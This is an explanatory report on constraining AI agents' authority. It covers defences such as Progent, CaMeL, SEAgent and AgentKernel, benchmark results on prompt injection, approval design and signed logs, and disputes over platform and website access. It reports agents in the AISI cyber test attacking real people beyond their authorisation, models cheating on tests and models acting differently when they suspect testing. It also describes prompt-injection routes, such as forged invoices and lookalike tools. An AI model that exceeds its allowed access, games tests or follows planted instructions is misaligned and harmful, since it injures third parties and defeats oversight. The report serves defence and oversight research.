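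A legitimate task can also require wider rules. If Northfield emails that the invoice is on its website, the agent needs a web tool that Dana didn't mention in the request. An attack would come through the same channel, so the solver can detect that the rules are being widened but can't determine whether the change is legitimate.

### Enforcement at system calls

A tool may do more than its name suggests. Suppose the program that reads PDF invoices contains malicious code that copies them to an outside server. When the agent calls read_pdf with the right file name, the call passes every rule above.

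Before each call, AgentKernel would work out which files and network addresses the tool needs. It would install that list in the Linux kernel through eBPF, a feature that lets privileged software add small checking programs to the kernel. The limits would also cover any process the tool started, and AgentKernel would pause a process that broke them. Microsoft Execution Containers also rely on the operating system to enforce a list, but the agent's developer writes that list, while AgentKernel would produce a new one for every call. Because eBPF is a Linux feature, Windows and macOS would need something equivalent.

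System-call rules can't restrict an action based on its meaning, because the kernel can't identify the recipient of an encrypted email or distinguish a payment to Northfield from a payment to a thief. AgentKernel therefore checks the purpose of an action when the agent calls a tool, then uses the kernel to hold the tool to what that check allowed. This would deal with the malicious PDF reader, but if the check accepted the thief's account number, the kernel would still allow the payment.

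Like AOS, AgentKernel can't check an agent that can reach its target another way, such as with a bank password it finds in a file. Whoever installs AgentKernel is responsible for blocking such routes.

### Approval requests

When SEAgent asks the user about a call, it shows the path the data took and explains the risk. The user can refuse the call (the default), allow it once, or always allow that pattern. Always allowing a pattern saves time but creates a permanent exception. If Dana always allows data from the mailbox to lead to payments, the exception will also apply to a forgery that arrives next month.

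People who receive many similar requests may start to approve them without thought. One remedy is to ask less often. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, only 6% of proposed rule changes widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval. Shi and colleagues also compared different ways of handling approval, using GPT-4o:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
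| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First set of rules, never changed | 2.5% |
| Every change approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

Automatically refusing every expansion was slightly safer than automatically approving every one. But Progent stopped nearly all the attacks even with automatic approval, which represents a user who agrees to everything, so most of the protection in this test came from the rules themselves.

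That is reassuring about careless approval, but only for these attacks. The person in the last setting studied the rules and removed unsuitable ones, and most clerks would do much less when handling dozens of requests a day. A forged message about changed bank details is also designed to make approval seem reasonable. Dana would have a better chance of noticing the fraud if the request showed that the account number came from the email and differed from the one in the register than if it showed only "Allow payment?"

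### An independent log

AgentKernel would record the arguments, time and result of every tool call, and sign the record with a key the agent can't reach. It would then compare the record with the agent's stated plan. If the agent claimed to have paid an invoice but had never called the payment tool, the comparison would reveal the missing call.

Sharma and Shah want the log to cover the steps before an action as well. Their log would link what the agent observed, what it proposed, the decision under the rules and what happened. It would also list the documents that went into the model's context. An investigator could then trace a false account number back to the email. That would be hard with a transcript that the agent can rewrite, as Claude Code and Codex CLI could in permissive mode.

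### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks that use banking, travel, messaging and office tools. It also has 35 goals for an attacker, whose instructions appear in the text that tools return. Peters-Gill and colleagues created MultiAgentDojo by dividing the tools among several agents, and tested five models on 949 combinations of task and attack. The table also includes Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten kinds of agent and five attack templates.

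| System | Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.0% |

SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark that uses planted text meant to trigger harmful actions or steal private data. Without protection, 7% to 80% of those attacks succeeded, depending on their type.

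Without CaMeL, the five models tested differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On this benchmark, CaMeL therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent on the last two models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model they tried. All the attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL crossed from one agent to another in the way that multi-CaMeL prevents.

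CaMeL caused the clearest drop in task success. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL commits to a plan before it sees any data. If it finds only half an invoice, it can't search for the rest, as an ordinary agent could, unless its program already includes that possibility. In other failures, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. These tests used CaMeL without its optional rules on data, so they measure only the effect of separating planning from untrusted text. Stricter rules might protect more but also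 block more work.

Progent had little effect on ordinary tasks. When attacked, agents often completed more of their real work with it than without it, presumably because they wasted less effort on the attackers' instructions.

SEAgent's results on ordinary work are mixed. Ji and colleagues tested it on API-Bank, a benchmark of 52 tools, and measured how many tool calls and arguments matched the correct answer. The average was 68.3% with SEAgent's memory system on and 73.0% for an unprotected agent, a difference they call modest. The score fell from 74.4% to 50.0% on tasks with two tools, but rose by 2 points on tasks with one tool and by 11 points on tasks with three or more.

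In another version of that test, SEAgent raised only two false alarms. Both came after the agent consulted Wikipedia, which SEAgent's labels marked as unfiltered. Ji and colleagues suggest marking Wikipedia as trusted. This would prevent the false alarms, but it would also let an attacker reach the agent through Wikipedia's pages, since anyone can edit them.

### Does stronger enforcement allow wider use?

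*AgentKernel* calls strong enforcement a "capability multiplier". It lets an operator judge whether the system can restrict an agent's payments to small amounts and registered suppliers, which is easier than judging whether to trust the agent with a payment tool. Operators could then safely connect agents to more tools, let them read more outside material and let them keep longer memories. In the terms used here, this would first increase the agents' authority, and they could accomplish more because they had access to more.

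The argument is plausible, but AgentKernel's designers have not measured the effect, and they say thorough testing of the system's speed and security is still to come. None of the studies above ran a direct test, which would fix an acceptable level of risk, let operators choose an agent's tools with and without the layer, and count the useful tasks completed in each case.

The CaMeL results suggest indirectly that whether enforcement widens the use of agents depends on how much risk it removes and how much work it blocks. Suppose a company won't use an agent if more than 1% of attacks on MultiAgentDojo succeed. Without protection, GPT-4.1 fails that requirement by a wide margin. With CaMeL, only 0.5% of attacks succeed, so the company could use the model for work it would otherwise have to rule out, although the agent would complete fewer tasks than an unprotected one. GPT-5.5 meets the requirement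 without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL would reduce the number of tasks completed with no benefit on this measure.

### Bad rules and wrong purposes

All these systems depend on someone choosing good rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because people easily make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and because malicious text might cause an update to loosen them. Progent's solver detects updates that loosen the rules, but the approver still has to reject them.

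Letting a model write the rules saves work, but some attacks still get through. On ASB, most of the attacks that got past Progent's model-written rules used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules that the researchers wrote by hand, with extra knowledge of which tools to trust, stopped all of them.

Intersecting several policies protects against one careless party, but not against three who are each lax because they assume the others have been strict. *AgentKernel* leaves open who should write an agent's limits and how to check that a tool's declared needs match its real behaviour.

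Even good rules can permit an action that serves the wrong purpose. Suppose Northfield, a registered supplier, sends an invoice for €1,840 for printing that nobody ordered, and Dana asks the agent to pay it. The account is correct, the amount is within both limits and the task needs exactly this payment. AgentKernel treats a bad decision that follows every policy as a reliability problem, not as one of the attacks it aims to stop. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

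The company can turn part of this question into a rule by requiring a matching purchase order and a record of delivery, both of which an ordinary program can check. But each rule covers only a kind of error someone anticipated, and many tasks have no equivalent of a purchase order.

### Different models with the same access

Rules allow the agent a range of actions, and the model chooses among them. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, showed how much that choice can matter when the range is wide.

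In July 2026, AISI was testing the cyber security capabilities of several models. It had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One model was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions.

In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined the conduct of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario with the same access, so the difference came from the models. However, the newer models also said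 more often that they were being tested, so they might behave less well when they believe a situation is real.

Other evidence also points to training. AISI had reported in July that every model in one set of cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models did not clearly do so more or less often. It concluded that training methods, including alignment training, strongly influenced this behaviour. While investigating separate incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning, but it could not identify a single cause in the model's training.

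A model's dispositions therefore partly determine whether a given level of access is safe. But they are a poor substitute for limits, since tighter network rules would have prevented contact with outsiders whatever the model tried. AISI responded by adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this incident with others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He said the technical causes differed, but in each case nobody was monitoring the agents. A signed log of every action would have helped investigators afterwards, but stopping the agents in time would have required a person or program to watch the log during the test.

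## Who can set limits on a deployed agent?

In the AISI tests, one institute chose the models, the tools and the network rules. In a workplace, separate organisations usually make those choices. Suppose Dana's employer puts an invoice agent on her Windows laptop. The employer rents the model from one company, which runs it on its own servers, and buys the harness from another. The agent sends email through an outside mail service and pays through a bank's website.

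| Who | Can restrict | Can see | Cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What the model tends to output, and who may rent it | Every prompt, with the documents and tool results in it, and every reply | The laptop, and what the harness does with a reply |
| Harness maker | Which tools the model gets, and when the agent must ask for approval | Whatever its software reports back | Programs outside the harness, and the model's training |
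| Operating-system owner | Files, devices, network connections and special system functions | What the system reports back about programs and their activity | The bank's and mail service's own systems |
| Employer | Which products to install, and which accounts, folders and passwords the agent gets | Its own logs, and what its suppliers share | The inside of a rented model, and usually the harness's code |
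| Mail service and bank | Requests to their own service | Those requests, and any identity that comes with them | Everything the agent does elsewhere |
| Government | What all the others may lawfully do | What the law makes them report or hand over | A single action at the moment it happens |

If the employer discovers that hidden text in an invoice has led the agent to forward invoices to a stranger, several parties can act, but none can recall the invoices already sent. The employer can cancel the agent's mail password, which stops the forwarding within minutes. The mail service can suspend the agent's mail account. If the mail tool is a registered connector, Microsoft can block it on Windows. The model developer can close the employer's account, but many harnesses work with several models, so the same agent could be running on a rival's model that afternoon. The harness maker can issue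 an update that requires consent for unfamiliar addresses, but this protects only customers who install it. A regulator might impose a fine a year later.

Those best placed to notice the problem often can't fix it. The model developer's servers received the hidden text, but the developer can't tell whether an email went out unless the harness includes the result in a later prompt. The bank can stop a payment but never sees the invoice it pays.

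The harness maker may be able to see more than anyone else, because the user's instructions, the model's replies and the tool results all pass through its software. How much it collects depends on the software's design and is sometimes disputed. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports a lawsuit that two users filed in November 2026, alleging that Comet kept collecting the address of every website they visited after they had turned off tracking in its settings. No court has ruled on the claim.

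### Testing a model and testing an agent

A model developer can test a model before release, but the employer can change what the agent does without changing the model. Suppose the developer tested the model with a command tool in a sandbox with no network. The model made no wrong payments because it had no way to pay anyone. If the employer later connects the same model to a bank account, those results can't be used to estimate how often it will pay the wrong account.

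A test that lasts one session can't show what happens when an agent saves a false account number to memory and uses it weeks later. An agent's access can also change without any edit to the agent, for example when a colleague shares the payroll folder with every account on the laptop.

The developer can't test every combination of tools, memories and permissions in advance. Twenty optional tools alone allow over a million possible sets. Testing only the largest set isn't enough, because more tools can make an agent worse, as they did in *OSWorld-MCP*. The harness alone can also change a model's score, so a developer that tests in a weak harness may underestimate what customers will get from the model.

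The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers part of this question. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models. They should test what a model can do using suitable methods, including harnesses and tools, under the conditions in which they expect people to use it. Under the code, giving a model access to more tools can also require its developer to update the model's safety report. Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

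Developers' safety frameworks have contained similar provisions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered agents as well as models, and called for a new assessment when a significant change in deployment made the old one inapplicable. Anthropic's policy that year required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities, even if the model itself had not changed.

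These rules fall on the model developer, who may not know what a customer has connected. It could find out to some extent, since descriptions of the tools are usually in the prompt, but a tool called "send_payment" might have a limit of €50 or no limit. Regulators are at an early stage too. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, write that the EU's AI Office acknowledged in August that regulatory strategies for agents were still preliminary. (Both are Google security executives, and they were arguing against an EU order to Google.)

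The employer has to test the assembled agent with its real tools and permissions but dummy accounts, and test it again after adding a tool, a memory or a folder. If the agent handles 300 test invoices without a wrong payment, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that pays 50 invoices a day would make a wrong payment every other day on average. This estimate also assumes that the real invoices resemble the test ones, and an attacker will try to send invoices that don't. The employer would still need a cap on payments and a list of approved accounts.

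### Models that people run themselves

Several rows of the table change if Dana's employer, or a thief, downloads an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware. The developer can't see the prompts and has no account it can shut down. The person running the model can train it further to remove refusals, choose or write a harness with no approval step, and turn off any sandbox on a machine they administer. Microsoft's containers and Google's rules for Android apps don't restrict an agent on someone's own Linux server.

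Other people's systems still impose limits. A bank requires a valid credential whichever model is behind the request. A mail service can block a sender, and a company that rents out servers can shut down a customer. The authorities can also enforce the law if they can find the person running the agent. In one respect, testing before release matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards or add a safeguard that everyone must use.

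Platform controls can protect the owner of a phone or laptop from an agent that runs on it, but they do much less to protect everyone else from an agent that its owner has set up to do harm.

### Android and rival assistants

A platform can also use its control against competitors. On Android, a downloaded assistant works inside an app sandbox, while Google's own assistant, Gemini, can use deeper system functions. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms must give rivals the same access to such functions as their own services have. The European Commission, which enforces the act, opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what this means for AI on Android, and adopted its decision on 16 July. The decision is legally binding. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that it carries no fine because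 proceedings of this kind don't examine whether a company has broken the law.

The E.U.'s order to Google covers 11 Android features. Google may require certification before an assistant can use five of them, but it must open the other six to any app, according to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026).

| Google may require certification | Open to any app |
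|---|---|
| Taking actions that other apps offer, including through AppFunctions | Starting the assistant with a long press of the home button |
| Operating other apps' screens in the background | Listening for a wake word, even with the display off |
| Changing system settings | Continuous data from the microphone, camera, screen and other sensors |
| Searching data that apps have agreed to share on the phone | Using the AI models that come with Android |
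| Offering suggestions based on what the user is doing | Installing and running other models on the phone |
| | Working in the background |

Users decide which features each assistant can access. Google must support most of this in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

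Google will write the certification terms, with a final version due by 1 May 2027, and each application must get an answer within four weeks. Independent bodies, which Google approves and can drop, can also certify assistants. The Hacker News reports that Google can't cancel a certificate one of these bodies has issued. But Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users (Wolters Kluwer, *Keeping the Gate*, 2026).

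Kleidermacher and Liderman object most strongly to the features that need no certificate. They argue that an unvetted app with continuous, hidden access to the microphone and screen would have what malware writers want. They also object that users must be given a way to bypass certification, which could let any app control the screen, and they say scammers are good at persuading people to grant such permissions. A dozen outside security specialists signed the post in support of closer consultation. Apple (2026) had also warned of privacy and security risks in the draft measures, though it has an interest in protecting its own operating system.

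An assistant that can operate every app on a phone is dangerous because it has nearly all of its owner's authority, and text planted in a message could redirect it. The same is true of Gemini, which already has that kind of access. According to The Hacker News, Google's own services currently reach the phone's sensors with fewer consent requests and warnings than other companies' apps. The Commission's decision requires equal conditions. Google might be able to comply by adding warnings to its own assistant instead of removing them from rivals' assistants, which would address some of its objections.

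Wolters Kluwer's analysis criticises the decision from the other side. The five features that need certification include most of what makes an assistant useful, namely finding out what the user is doing and acting on it. A rival can't match Gemini until it passes a test whose terms Google writes. One permitted condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Outsiders can't check this the way they can check whether a function works. In an earlier decision, the Commission refused to let Apple choose who benefits.

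Both criticisms may be right, since the rules could be too loose for the microphone and too vague for screen control. Some conditions would be fairly easy to verify, such as asking before each payment or keeping a log that the assistant can't edit. Resistance to planted instructions is harder to verify, because a certifier can only estimate it by testing attacks it has thought of, and the assistant's maker may switch models a month later. A certificate would need to list the model, tools and settings it covers, and the changes that would invalidate it.

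Google announced on 29 September that it had appealed to the EU's General Court, saying the order would "weaken vital security protections on Android" (Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*). It also asked the court to suspend a separate order about sharing search data, and a spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order to open up* linked the request only to that order. The court had not ruled on the request by early November, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). The deadlines in the Android order therefore stand unless the court annuls it.

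### When the phone maker agrees and the apps refuse

Apps can refuse to work with an agent even when the operating system permits it. In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a version of its Doubao assistant built into the operating system of a ZTE phone, the Nubia M153. The operators of several Chinese apps blocked or restricted the assistant, citing privacy and security. These included the payment service Alipay, the shopping apps Taobao and Pinduoduo, the food-delivery app Ele.me and some banks.

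A bank has good reason to worry about an assistant that operates a customer's phone screen. The bank may be unable to tell whether the customer or the assistant pressed "confirm", and it would then lose one of its protections against fraud. A shopping app's reasons are more mixed. Alibaba, which owns Taobao, has its own assistant, Qwen, that can place orders through Taobao's delivery service. If people start their shopping in Doubao instead, ByteDance gains influence over which shop gets the order. Blocking an agent can therefore keep out both a security risk and a competitor, and the company's stated reason doesn't show which mattered more.

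### Amazon and Perplexity

A dispute in the United States has gone further, because Amazon took Perplexity to court over Comet. The outcome so far has depended on how the agent's software is divided between two places. When a user asks Comet's Assistant to find something on Amazon:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.

2. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.

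3. The browser on the user's computer carries them out, and it is this browser that contacts Amazon, using the customer's own account.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated 31 October, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and demanded that the agent identify itself. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

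On 9 March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. The court thus added the website's permission to the limits on an agent's effective authority.

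The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. The law punishes someone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the user was therefore the one accessing Amazon, with the agent's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. They limited the ruling to the facts in the record. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that the question was new to the courts.

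On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal (FindLaw). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its lawsuit, and now says that Perplexity told the appeals court something that its own servers contradict (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case is still undecided, but by 1 December the district judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit and allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

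The appeals court's reasoning may not protect an agent that runs on a company's server, because then the company's machine, rather than the user's computer, contacts Amazon. Harness makers therefore have a legal reason to keep the browser on the customer's device, even where running it on a separate machine in a data centre would protect the customer's files better.

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve agents, either. According to Mondaq's summary, website owners can still rely on their terms of service and on technical blocks. Constantin reports that Amazon later blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

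Amazon argues that a company that makes purchases for other people should act openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food-delivery apps do with restaurants. It also complains that Comet gives customers a much worse shopping experience. A shop does have to deal with the returns and complaints when an agent buys the wrong thing. But Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, competes with Comet because it can also buy things automatically, and a customer who shops through Comet might never look at the products Amazon wants to promote.

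The appeals court gave weight to that side, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, had joined Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI research group EleutherAI in filing a brief that supported Perplexity. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also filed a brief opposing Amazon's reading of the law (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*).

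### Who is the agent, and who sent it?

Part of the Amazon dispute is about the "user-agent string", the text a browser sends to websites to name itself. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when a customer had switched on the Assistant. With such a string, Amazon could have recognised the agent and blocked it.

A string is weak evidence because any program can send any name. The signed identity cards in *AgentKernel* would be much harder to fake, but they are useful only if websites and agent makers accept the same kind. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards and open protocols for agents, as well as research on their security and identity. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how organisations could adapt existing identity standards to agents,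 with questions about how to identify an agent, how to give it limited permissions on someone's behalf, and how to keep a record that links its actions to that person. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, and a concept paper is an early step towards guidance.

Companies are working on narrower versions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records, called mandates, to connect a user's request with a particular shopping basket and payment. If Dana's agent had to present a mandate for one payment of €1,840 to Northfield's registered account, the bank could refuse a payment to any other account without reading the invoice or trusting the model.

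Better identification would give shops options between admitting unknown programs and blocking every agent. A shop could, for example, accept agents from makers that handle complaints, and cap what each agent may spend in a day. But the shop could also turn away a competitor's agents more easily. As long as that is the likely result, companies like Perplexity have little reason to adopt a standard that makes their agents recognisable, unless the law or a contract also gives those agents some right to be served.
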